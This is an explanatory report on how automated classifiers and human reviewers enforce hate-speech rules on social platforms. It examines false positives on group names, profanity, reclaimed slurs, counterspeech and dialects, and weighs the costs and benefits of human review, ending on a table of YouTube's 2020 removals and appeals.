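# Human review of automated hate-speech decisions: its effect on wrongly labelled users, and its costs

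## How a post or a user comes to be labelled hateful

Large social media platforms forbid hate speech and use both software and people to enforce the ban. The software is a classifier, a program that labels a post or scores how likely it is to be hateful. It may be a small model trained for this one job or a general-purpose large language model. Classifiers flag some people who have attacked nobody, including some who quote abuse to object to it, and miss some posts that do attack someone. Platforms also employ reviewers, who decide whether a live post breaks the rules, partly to correct these errors. How much reviewers can correct depends on when in the process they see a post and on the rule they have to apply.

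### What counts as hate speech

Most platforms define hate speech as an attack on people because of a protected characteristic, meaning a trait the platform lists, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, does not count attacks on concepts or institutions. Meta therefore generally allows a post that calls a religion's doctrine absurd, but removes one that compares its followers to insects. The lists differ slightly between platforms. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* also protects military veterans and the victims of major violent events. X protects age on its own, while Meta protects it only in combination with another characteristic.

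Offensive speech is abusive, profane or insulting language that does not target a protected group. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used this definition to audit 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Twitter's hate policy at the time did not prohibit such language, though it may still break another rule, such as one against harassing an individual. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day's tweets, gives "Venezuelans are useless" as an example of hateful speech and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" as an example of merely offensive speech. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Since the two share much of their vocabulary, a classifier has many chances to confuse them.

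A false positive is a post or user labelled hateful that is not hateful under the rule being applied, so a label can be correct under one rule and a false positive under another. The HateDay annotators (people who label posts to train or test a classifier, or for research) marked "Greens are vermin" as hateful because their guidelines allowed political groups as targets. Meta, YouTube and X do not list political affiliation as a protected characteristic. A classifier trained on labels like these would produce false positives on all three platforms, even if it reproduced the labels correctly. Platforms also change their rules. An earlier version of Meta's policy gave "I hate" and "I despise", directed at a protected group, as examples of violations. Meta has since dropped those examples, although the policy's preamble still mentions contempt and disgust.

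Meta and YouTube make exceptions to their hate-speech rules, so the same words can be allowed or forbidden depending on why someone posted them. Meta lets people repeat a slur or someone else's hate speech to condemn it or report on it, and lets members of a group use a slur about themselves, but it may remove the post if the intention is unclear. YouTube makes similar exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, but the context has to appear in the video's images or sound, and an explanation in the title is not enough.

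### One post through the pipeline

One tweet in the HateDay dataset reads, "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" The writer is asking about someone else's hateful remark, and the annotators labelled the tweet neutral. The classifiers nonetheless gave it one of the highest hate scores in its sample. This section follows the tweet through the steps that a large platform would take today.

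Labelling begins before a post is written, when annotators sort thousands of examples into categories and engineers fit a classifier to their answers. The 2026 audit used its labels for testing rather than training, but they show how labels are made. Three native speakers judged each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. The lead researcher then checked every tweet that had received at least one vote for hateful. The annotators' agreement was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even trained people working from a detailed codebook agree only moderately, so the classifier has to learn from an inconsistent standard.

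The labels also usually leave out the speaker's intention. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a survey of platform policies and detection models, reports that platforms often make intention part of the rule, while training data usually reduce each post to "hate speech" or "not hate speech". One result is that ToxicBERT, an openly available classifier, flags a joking threat to kill a housemate over unwashed dishes as toxic and threatening.

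The classifier then assigns a high score to the tweet about Ukrainians, in which a nationality appears next to a dehumanising word. (A large language model may return only a verdict, without a score.) The platform sets a threshold and flags or removes posts that score above it. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer, according to the company's *How enforcement technology works* (2022).

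TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, gives a more detailed account. TikTok's software scans each upload before it appears. If the scan finds no problem, the post goes up. If the software has high confidence that the post breaks a rule, it removes the post with no person involved. In effect, TikTok uses two thresholds and sends anything between them to a reviewer. The company says it uses automatic removal where violations are most clear-cut, such as nudity and youth safety, and it lists hate speech among the subjects that need a moderator who understands context. The tweet about Ukrainians should therefore go to a reviewer, though a high enough score could still get it removed automatically.

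A post that goes to review joins a queue. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Using classifier scores to choose what reviewers see first is called triage. The reviewer reads the post, applies the rule with its exceptions, and either clears the post or takes it down. Meta also uses every reviewer's decision to train the classifier, so reviewers also act as annotators, and the classifier can learn a mistake they make often enough.

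If the tweet is removed, its author should be notified. TikTok notifies users of a removal, gives a reason and lets them appeal to a moderator. If an appeal to Meta succeeds, the company restores the post and cancels any related penalty.

People make judgements when they annotate training data, review flagged posts and hear appeals. Bad annotation affects every post the classifier scores afterwards. A bad review directly affects one post, and can affect others only if the classifier is retrained on it. An appeal can help only a user who files one, and by then the post has usually been down for a while.

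### A million posts

A classifier can look accurate and still produce many false positives. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 2,900 are hateful. That proportion, 0.29%, is the average Tonneau and colleagues measured across eight languages on Twitter. The error rates that follow are made up for illustration.

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the 2,900 hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 997,100. It then flags 2,610 hateful posts and misses 290, which are false negatives. It also flags 9,971 posts that are not hateful. These false positives outnumber the correct flags by nearly four to one.

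Recall is the share of hateful posts that get flagged, here 2,610 out of 2,900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 2,610 out of 12,581, or about 21%. If the platform removed everything the classifier flagged, roughly four removals in five would affect a user who had broken no hate speech rule. Precision is low more because hateful posts are rare than because the classifier is poor. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of non-hateful posts, but there are more than 300 times as many of these as hateful posts.

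If reviewers check every flagged post before the platform removes any, and misjudge 10% of both the innocent and the hateful ones, they wrongly confirm the flags on about 997 of the 9,971 innocent posts. They wrongly clear 261 of the hateful ones.

| | Software alone | Software, then reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 2,610 | 2,349 |
| Innocent posts removed | 9,971 | about 997 |
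| Hateful posts left online | 290 | 551 |
| Precision of removals | about 21% | about 70% |
| Recall of removals | 90% | 81% |
| Reviews needed | 0 | 12,581 |

Review spares almost 9,000 innocent posts. The price is 12,581 human decisions and nearly twice as much hate left online.

A platform could also increase precision without hiring reviewers by raising the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting flags half of the hateful posts and 0.05% of the others. It would remove 1,450 hateful posts and about 499 innocent ones, for a precision of about 74%. This is slightly higher than with reviewers, but it would leave 1,450 hateful posts online instead of 551. Lowering the threshold would bring back the false positives. With software alone, a platform can reduce both kinds of error only by using a better classifier.

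*NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech detection on Nigerian Twitter, says that human review replaces the trade-off between precision and recall with one between cost and recall. A lower threshold for flagging posts catches more hate but sends more posts to reviewers. Cost fully replaces precision in this trade-off only if reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly judge 10% of innocent posts to be hateful, every additional thousand innocent posts in the queue leads to a hundred wrongful removals.

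The classifier in this example also performs better than publicly available ones. When Tonneau and colleagues tested such classifiers on their sample, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, a large language model that newer ones have since surpassed, achieved high recall only with very low precision. On average, about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. At the prevalence used here, a threshold that caught half the hateful posts would flag about 32,000 posts in a million, and fewer than 5% of those flags would be correct. Platforms' private classifiers may well do better, since they can use a user's history and the surrounding conversation.

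Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of the company's enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Those are global averages, not figures for hate speech, where context matters more than it does for, say, nudity. Precision also doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up.

### From posts to accounts

A wrong label on a post can lead to a penalty for the user who posted it. When Meta removes a post, it may add a strike to the user's account, and each strike lasts for a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties for most violations on Facebook. The first strike brings a warning. Strikes two to six temporarily block the user from particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh brings a one-day ban on creating any content, the eighth a three-day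 ban, the ninth a week-long ban, and the tenth and each later strike a 30-day ban. A user who keeps breaking the rules may lose the account. YouTube usually starts with a warning too, but may terminate the channel after three strikes within 90 days.

At the error rates in the example, someone who writes 1,000 harmless posts in a year can expect ten wrongful removals on a platform that removes whatever the classifier flags. If each one counts as a strike and the user never appeals, that is enough for a 30-day ban under Facebook's ladder of penalties. With reviewers, the expected number falls to one, which means a warning. Real errors are not spread evenly across users, though, and someone who often quotes or discusses hate speech would accumulate strikes much faster than this average suggests. When Meta relaxed its penalties in 2023, its head of content policy, Monika Bickert, gave as one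 reason that "we know we don't always get it right", Gizmodo reported.

Users can have trouble finding out what penalty they face. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that one Meta page mentions a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another only after ten. Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking the rules. Meta limits a user's ability to broadcast live, and the next penalty is permanent removal of the account. Meta can also disable an account for a single violation that it considers egregious, such as a credible threat to someone's life.

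### Who should decide

There are three main positions on the role people should play. Tonneau and colleagues would use classifiers only to rank posts for review, so that a person decides every removal. TikTok lets software act alone when its confidence is high and has a person decide the doubtful cases. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", in which software makes most decisions while people write the rules, test the systems and make the final decisions in the most serious cases, such as appeals against the loss of an account.

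## Which users classifiers wrongly label as hateful

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in posts that annotators marked as hateful. Many of these words also appear in harmless posts, because people name the group they belong to, swear at video games, use slurs about themselves and quote insults to object to them. Others write in a dialect, or in a mixture of languages, that is rare in the classifier's training data. These users are wrongly labelled as hateful more often than others, whether a person or a program makes the final decision.

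### Group names

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, which websites use to score their users' posts, on harmless sentences such as "Being Muslim is fun". On a scale from 0 to 1, the services gave that sentence an average toxicity score of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". Replacing "straight" with "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average. Scores were not higher for every minority, however. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, while "Being White is fun" scored 0.33.

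The likely cause is the training data. Hateful posts often name the group they target, so the name becomes associated with hate. In HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, 85% of the posts that contained a neutral name for one of these groups were labelled hateful. A classifier trained on such data can label most of these posts correctly from the name alone.

For the full audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each split about evenly between hateful and harmless posts. Civil Comments has long comments, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. SBIC has real posts that often imply a stereotype without stating it, and ToxiGen has partly machine-written statements that mostly avoid slurs. The table gives the share of harmless posts that each service flagged.

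| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google) | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

A service with a low rate in this table may still miss most hateful statements. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones. The datasets are also much harder to classify than ordinary posts, most of which mention no protected group and contain no slur. The rates are therefore better for comparing services than for predicting how many harmless posts a platform would wrongly remove.

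Classifiers flagged harmless statements about some groups far more often than others. ToxiGen contains 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. For some groups in ToxiGen, its false positive rate reached 99%. The way the auditors interpreted the scores may explain part of this. Google's service also scores text for topics such as religion and health, and the auditors took the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset. If those categories included topics, a harmless sentence about Judaism would count as flagged for being about religion.

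AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than chance. It doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. On Civil Comments, the services of Amazon, OpenAI and Jigsaw all did worst on posts about LGBTQ people and second worst on posts about Black people. OpenAI's AUC was 72% on posts about LGBTQ people and 87% on posts about Latinos, a gap that changing the threshold would not remove.

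Hartmann and colleagues then read 928 of the false positives, using a method that estimates how much each word added to the score. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the errors at four of the services and 6% at Perspective. Plain descriptions of hateful events or ideas made up another 9% to 35%. The researchers thought 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives did look hateful, so the datasets' labels contain errors too.

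The OpenAI model dated from March 2023 and Google's was built on PaLM 2. Both companies have since released several generations of language models, so the individual percentages are out of date, and only a repeat of the audit would show how much of the pattern remains.

### Profanity

Words such as "dumb" and "crap" were among the largest contributors to the false positives of Microsoft's service, so a post calling a film dumb could be wrongly flagged. The other large audit of 2025, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found a similar weakness in AutoMod, the chat filter offered by the live-streaming site Twitch. AutoMod holds suspect messages for the channel's moderators to review. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set its filters against discrimination to their strictest level and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets in channels that nobody else could see.

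AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones. The rate for harmless messages ranged from 2% on ToxiGen to 41% on DynaHate, a dataset written to fool classifiers. Nearly 73% of the false positives on DynaHate contained profanity. This alone doesn't prove that the profanity caused them, since swearing may be common throughout DynaHate. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had let through and replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

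Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way or as a term of endearment. To test whether Twitch's AutoMod allows such uses, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, write harmless educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive words and phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Every sentence was built around a sensitive term, so these figures don't measure how common such messages are on Twitch. A moderator can still release a blocked message, but in a live chat the conversation may have moved on by then.

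The audit also tested whether AutoMod's decision on a message depends on earlier messages. AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless ones came in between. The test was weak because the messages were unrelated, so a system that used the whole chat might well have made the same decisions.

### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use slurs for their own group without hostility, as in the tweet "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" A classifier that reacts to the slur will flag the tweet. The obvious remedy is to have members of the group label the training data, assuming they will recognize when a slur isn't hostile.

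Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They recruited 21 annotators who were Black, LGBTQ or women to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs aimed at those groups. Each annotator worked on a slur against a group they belonged to. They said whether the use was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

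The annotators barely agreed. No question scored above 0.33 for any of the slurs on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 on whether and how a slur was reclaimed, and from 0.17 to 0.20 on whether to report a post by a member of the group. Some of the disagreement came from differences in cultural knowledge. For example, one person took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

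Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement reflects how a community uses a word and shouldn't be treated as annotator error. The study can't fully establish this. The annotators came mostly from networks of AI researchers, received no training and saw only the text, so confusion about the task could also have lowered agreement. The sample was also small, with six to nine people judging each slur. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a few members of a group can supply the correct answer for everyone in it.

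Whether a post has a single correct label depends on the rule. Meta lets members of a group use a slur about themselves, so its rule gives a right answer, but that answer depends on facts about the author that the annotators could not see. Their disagreement shows that the text alone doesn't determine the label. If the rule instead depended on whether the community finds a use acceptable, there might be no single right answer. A classifier trained on majority-vote labels would then enforce the majority's view on the rest of the group. Under either rule, a false positive rate for reclaimed slurs depends heavily on who labelled the posts.

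The study also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's scores. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if the author was assumed not to be Black, and 0.42 if the author was assumed to be. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if their authors were not Black. It scored none of them below 0.40. It also gave a high score to a tweet about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, because the tweet used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also a slur for gay men.

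### Quotation and counterspeech

The tweet about Ukrainians in the previous section got a high score because it repeated someone else's insult. Counterspeech, which answers or condemns hate, can get a high score for the same reason. A post such as "Anyone who calls refugees parasites should be ashamed" contains a protected group and a dehumanising word, and only the rest of the sentence shows that the author objects. Hartmann and colleagues attribute between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives to counterspeech. Neutral mentions of a group account for a larger share at most services, but errors on counterspeech silence people who are arguing against hate.

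Human annotators make the same mistake. In one set of labelled Twitter users, annotators marked as hateful someone who vigorously opposed the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.

### Dialects and mixed languages

Research since 2019 has found that classifiers flag African American English more often than other English. Vocabulary is part of the reason. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) cites an analysis in which Perspective linked words such as "dope" with toxicity, so a post calling a song dope would be more likely to be rated toxic. *HierSentNet* (2024) reported that a detector flagged tweets containing one term common in African American English at more than twice the base rate.

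Mixing languages can change a decision even when the meaning stays the same. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, compared about 3,000 English posts with versions that mixed Tamil and English. Their system, like TikTok's, used two thresholds and sent posts that scored between them to a reviewer. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous".

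Overall, the share of harmless posts the system flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, and the share of all posts it sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. Wrongly allowed hate fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, so the system had become more likely to flag posts or send them to review, whether they were hateful or harmless. The researchers had trained the classifier and set its thresholds on English alone, and the same score had a different meaning in the mixed text.

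The size of the effect depends on the model. With a different classifier, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. Both classifiers were small models of an older type, and software had generated the mixed-language posts, so the study is weak evidence of how a current large model would handle what Tamil speakers actually write. But it shows how a platform can apply the same thresholds to everyone and still delay some users' posts twice as often as others'.

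### What the text leaves out

Reclaimed slurs and quotations are hard to classify because platforms' rules often depend on the author's intention. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* argues that a system that sees only the text will keep wrongly flagging some posts and missing others, however well it is trained, because a short text is poor evidence of what its author intended, even to a human reader.

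Researchers have done little to supply the missing evidence. The annotation instructions for 20 of the 42 datasets in the survey mentioned intent, and 15 of the datasets gave annotators some context, such as the rest of the conversation. Of 168 papers on detection, 16 used information about the user and only two used a platform's policy or rules.

Some approaches to moderation judge a post by its effects rather than its author's intent, since a slur can hurt a reader whatever the author meant. A platform that banned certain words outright would by definition have fewer false positives, but it would silence just as many people who meant no harm. Meta's rule partly disregards intent, because it lets the company remove a post when the author's intention is unclear. Such a removal can be correct under the rule even if the author was condemning hate, so error rates measured against the rule understate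 how many well-meaning users lose posts.

A better model might also make better use of context. In the survey's small test, four older classifiers relied heavily on individual words, while GPT-3.5's answers varied with the context it was given. Current language models are far more capable and can read a whole thread, the author's profile and the platform's rules before they decide. This weakens the claim that software can't interpret context, but not the first part of the argument, that a model can't use evidence it isn't given.

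There is little direct evidence on how much the extra context helps. Shukla and colleagues found that several language models given Twitch's guidelines caught more hate than AutoMod, but this doesn't show how many false positives they produced. In Tonneau and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.1 reached high recall only by flagging many harmless tweets. A useful test would have a current model judge the same posts with and without the thread and the author's profile, but published results of that kind are hard to find.

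To recognise a reclaimed slur, a platform would need to know or guess whether the author is Black or gay. Chance and colleagues oppose such guessing because it supports surveillance. The survey suggests asking people about their purpose before they post, which could help someone who is quoting abuse to condemn it, though a hostile user can lie.

### Labelling people

Whether a platform suspends a user can also depend on the account as a whole, not just on a single post. Tonneau and colleagues found that the users Twitter suspended tended to have new accounts with few signs of good standing, and had more flagged content elsewhere than users it did not suspend. This held whether or not the tweet that the annotators read was hateful.

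Ahmed and colleagues used data on about 5,000 Twitter users, 11% of whom annotators had labelled as hateful. Their models combined each user's tweets and activity with information about the accounts linked to that user by retweets. The researchers hoped the retweet network would help a model interpret the user's language correctly, since people often associate with others of the same background.

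Using network information may reduce racial bias. A model without it wrongly labelled 20% of harmless African American users as hateful, compared with 15% of other harmless users. The best model with network information wrongly labelled none of the African American users and 11% of the others. But the sample included only 128 harmless African American users, so a model with a true error rate of 2% could still have made no errors among them.

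Only 46% of the users the best model labelled hateful were also labelled hateful by the annotators. Hateful users would probably be a smaller share of users on a real platform than the 11% in this dataset. If they made up 1% of 10,000 users, a model with the same error rates would correctly label about 77 users as hateful and wrongly label about 1,100.

More than half of the wrongly labelled users also had a hateful neighbour in the network, compared with 3% of the users whom the model correctly cleared, a pattern Ahmed and colleagues call "guilt by association". For example, a journalist who retweets extremists to document what they say could look much like a supporter. However, when the researchers closely examined 20 wrongly labelled users, five seemed hateful after all, suggesting that the annotators had made the mistake in those cases.

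That study's methods and its picture of Twitter are now out of date. Later work has drawn on users' past posts. *A Unified Multi-Task Learning Architecture for Hate Detection Leveraging User-Based Information* (2024) describes running a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, over 50 past posts by each user. The classifier marked about seven of the 50 as hateful for users in the hateful class, and around two for users in the neutral class. This gap helps distinguish the two classes, but at that rate a neutral user with 1,000 past posts would have about 40 marked as hateful. A system that counted marked posts without adjusting for how much someone posts would therefore tend to flag its most active users.

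Strikes are also part of a user's history, but unlike a judgment based on the user's network, each strike comes from a decision about a particular post, which the user can appeal. However, the errors described above tend to affect the same people repeatedly, so their strikes add up. In the earlier example without reviewers, a user would receive a 30-day ban under Facebook's penalties after about 1,000 harmless posts. Someone who writes mostly about their own minority group, and whose posts the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the time instead of 1%, would receive the same ban after about 100.

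Some systems also base the penalty on the classifier's confidence. According to *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a paper on choosing penalties for abusive accounts, they may remove fake engagement in less certain cases and take down whole accounts in more certain ones. This would be a poor safeguard for hate speech, since a classifier can label a harmless post hateful with high confidence when it contains a slur. Users can also be penalized for their profiles. One person interviewed by Chance and colleagues said they lost a Facebook Marketplace account because their bio contained the word "trans".

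## The case for a person deciding every removal

People who want a person to decide every removal argue that classifiers are accurate enough to choose which posts a person should read, but not to remove posts on their own. To remove a post, a classifier has to be right about that post. It can be useful for filling a review queue if it just scores hateful posts higher than most others, and a mistake then takes up a reviewer's time instead of removing a user's post.

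Tonneau and colleagues argue in their 2026 audit that a person should decide every removal, because without human review platforms leave more hate online and remove more legitimate speech. They accept that reviewers also make mistakes, and propose to reduce these through targeted training, clear guidelines and having several people judge each post independently.

Other critics of automated removal ask for less than a human decision in every case. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), the Oversight Board accepts that platforms need automation to find posts that may break the rules, and says automation works for a large portion of moderation. It objects to removal by software alone when the software has a limited ability to understand context. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, told the Board that Meta's tools repeatedly miss context,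 particularly outside English. This is a complaint about accuracy, which better software could in principle resolve. York and McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, ask in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* for accountability to keep pace with automation.

### Before removal or on appeal

A person can review a post before the platform removes it, or only after the author appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these appeals. YouTube sends appeals to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, according to its *Transparency Report*.

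Review on appeal is much cheaper because few people appeal, but that is also its main weakness. Users appealed the removal of fewer than 3% of the videos YouTube took down in the spring of 2020, so very few removals were reviewed by a person on appeal. Review before removal protects users who don't know they can appeal or don't think it's worth the trouble.

An appeal has one advantage over review before removal, because it lets the author explain the post. The Oversight Board reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of the users who appealed used a new option to add context. Of those, one in five said they had been raising awareness, and one in three said they had been joking. Some were presumably lying, but a reviewer who sees a post before its removal usually has no explanation from the author. A platform that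 reviewed every removal would therefore still need appeals.

### How classifiers do on ordinary tweets

The best evidence for this position comes from HateDay, which Tonneau and colleagues built to test classifiers on what people actually post. They took all 375 million tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022 and removed the retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries whose users tweet mainly in English (the United States, Nigeria, India and Kenya), for a total of 240,000.

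In HateDay, as in the 2026 audit, three annotators judged each tweet and the majority decided. Each team first practised on batches of 100 posts until its agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha. All three annotators then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, which is less impressive than it sounds because most tweets are obviously harmless. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The 2026 audit's figure is lower, at 0.29%, probably in part because HateDay also counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample.

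The researchers compared classifiers by their average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the tweets from the highest score to the lowest and worked down the list. At each hateful tweet, they noted what share of the tweets up to and including that one were hateful, and then they averaged those shares. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and one that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of all tweets that are hateful, which here is under 1%.

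Across all the classifiers, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of test cases that researchers designed to probe known weaknesses. Precision was lower on HateDay partly because hate is much rarer in ordinary tweets than in most test sets. The made-up classifier in the earlier example had a precision of 21% when 0.29% of posts were hateful, but it would have a precision of 99% on a test set that was half hateful. A high score on such a test is therefore little help in estimating how many innocent users a platform would silence.

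The average also includes some weak classifiers. The table shows the average precision of the classifier that did best on the real tweets in each language, which was Perspective for every language except German.

| Language | HateCheck | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 97.2% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | not covered | 11.1% |
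| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | not covered | 6.5% |

The five European languages averaged 23.1% and the other three 9.3%. English did no better than Arabic, although it has more labelled training data than any other language. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Classifiers did better where the groups that academic datasets focus on more closely matched the groups that people attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Political hate was common in English tweets but rare in the datasets. In India, where the match was closer, the best classifier reached 42.9%.

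These comparisons are rough because the samples contained few hateful tweets (only 31 in Kenya's), but the overall result is more reliable. The best classifier did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold in any language or country. Offensive tweets were a large part of the problem, making up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets on average. In English, Arabic and Portuguese, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

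An obvious objection is that these classifiers are old. The researchers chose them in August 2024, and most were small models of a type that predates the current generation of language models. The test also did not suit the two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which were small versions with 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked whether a post was "hateful" or "non-hateful" without defining either term or stating that attacks on political groups counted. The researchers ran the prompt only three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This method allows only four different scores, so it ranks tweets crudely and probably lowered the models' results.

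GPT-5.1's low precision in the 2026 audit is a partial answer to the objection, but newer models may do better, and a platform can give its model the full rules and the surrounding conversation. To match software and reviewers combined in the earlier example, a classifier alone would have to catch 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flag only about one innocent post in a thousand, instead of one in a hundred. If a platform could show that its classifier did this on a random sample of its own posts in each language, there would be much less reason to review every removal.

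Tonneau and colleagues doubt that better models will solve the problem entirely, because even human annotators agree only moderately on what counts as hate speech. This gives limited support to human review, since reviewers will also have trouble with ambiguous posts.

### What reviewers would see

The classifiers in HateDay were bad at deciding which tweets were hateful but fairly good at ranking them. Reviewers who read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would see 20% to 40% of all the hate in most of the languages and countries. Reading the top 10% would show them 70% to 90%, except in Turkish, where they would see only 40%.

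The next table applies these ranges to a million tweets, of which 7,000 are hateful, the average rate in HateDay.

| Share of tweets reviewed | Tweets reviewed | Hateful tweets among them | Other tweets among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,400 to 2,800 | 7,200 to 8,600 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 4,900 to 6,300 | 93,700 to 95,100 |

The last column gives the simplest argument for human review. If the platform automatically removed every tweet in the top 1%, most of the removals would be wrong. Reviewers would leave most of those tweets up. The calculation assumes that reviewers always agree with HateDay's annotators, so it gives the most that review could achieve. The Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* (2025), which summarises a talk by Tonneau, says that software and reviewers together could deal with more than 80% of hate "with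 minimal error". The ranking results alone can't establish that the error would be minimal.

The workload is heavy, since reviewing ten percent of a day's tweets would mean reading 19,300 in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. The 2026 audit concludes that large platforms could afford enough review to prevent most exposure to hate. But HateDay shows that if they pay for reviewers to read only the top 1% of tweets, no person ever sees 60% to 80% of the hate. Under a strict rule that a person must decide every removal, all of that unseen hate stays online.

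Review before removal also leaves hateful posts visible while they wait in the queue. Automatic removal can be very fast. Three quarters of the videos YouTube took down in the second quarter of 2020 had been viewed ten times or fewer, according to the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. Many of those videos would have had few viewers anyway, but reviewers working through a queue would struggle to remove a fast-spreading post as quickly.

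A platform can shorten the wait for the most widely seen hate by having reviewers check it first. In their simulation, Tonneau and colleagues did this by ranking tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they attracted in their first ten minutes. A platform could also show a flagged post to fewer people until someone reviewed it. This would protect potential targets, but software would again be penalising innocent users without a person's approval, though more mildly than by removing their posts.

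The delay from human review also has to be compared with how platforms handle hate speech now. About 80% of the hateful tweets in the 2026 audit were still online five months after posting, and hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to be gone than others. Removing them after a few hours in a review queue would have been much faster in most cases.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

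In the spring of 2020, the pandemic provided something close to a test of moderation with fewer people. YouTube's software normally flags videos for reviewers to assess, and each quarter the reviewers clear millions of them, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With most reviewers at home, the company could either limit removals to what the remaining staff could check or let software remove more videos on its own. It chose to let software remove more, knowing that some of them would have broken no rules.

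| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | just under 3% | just under 3% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

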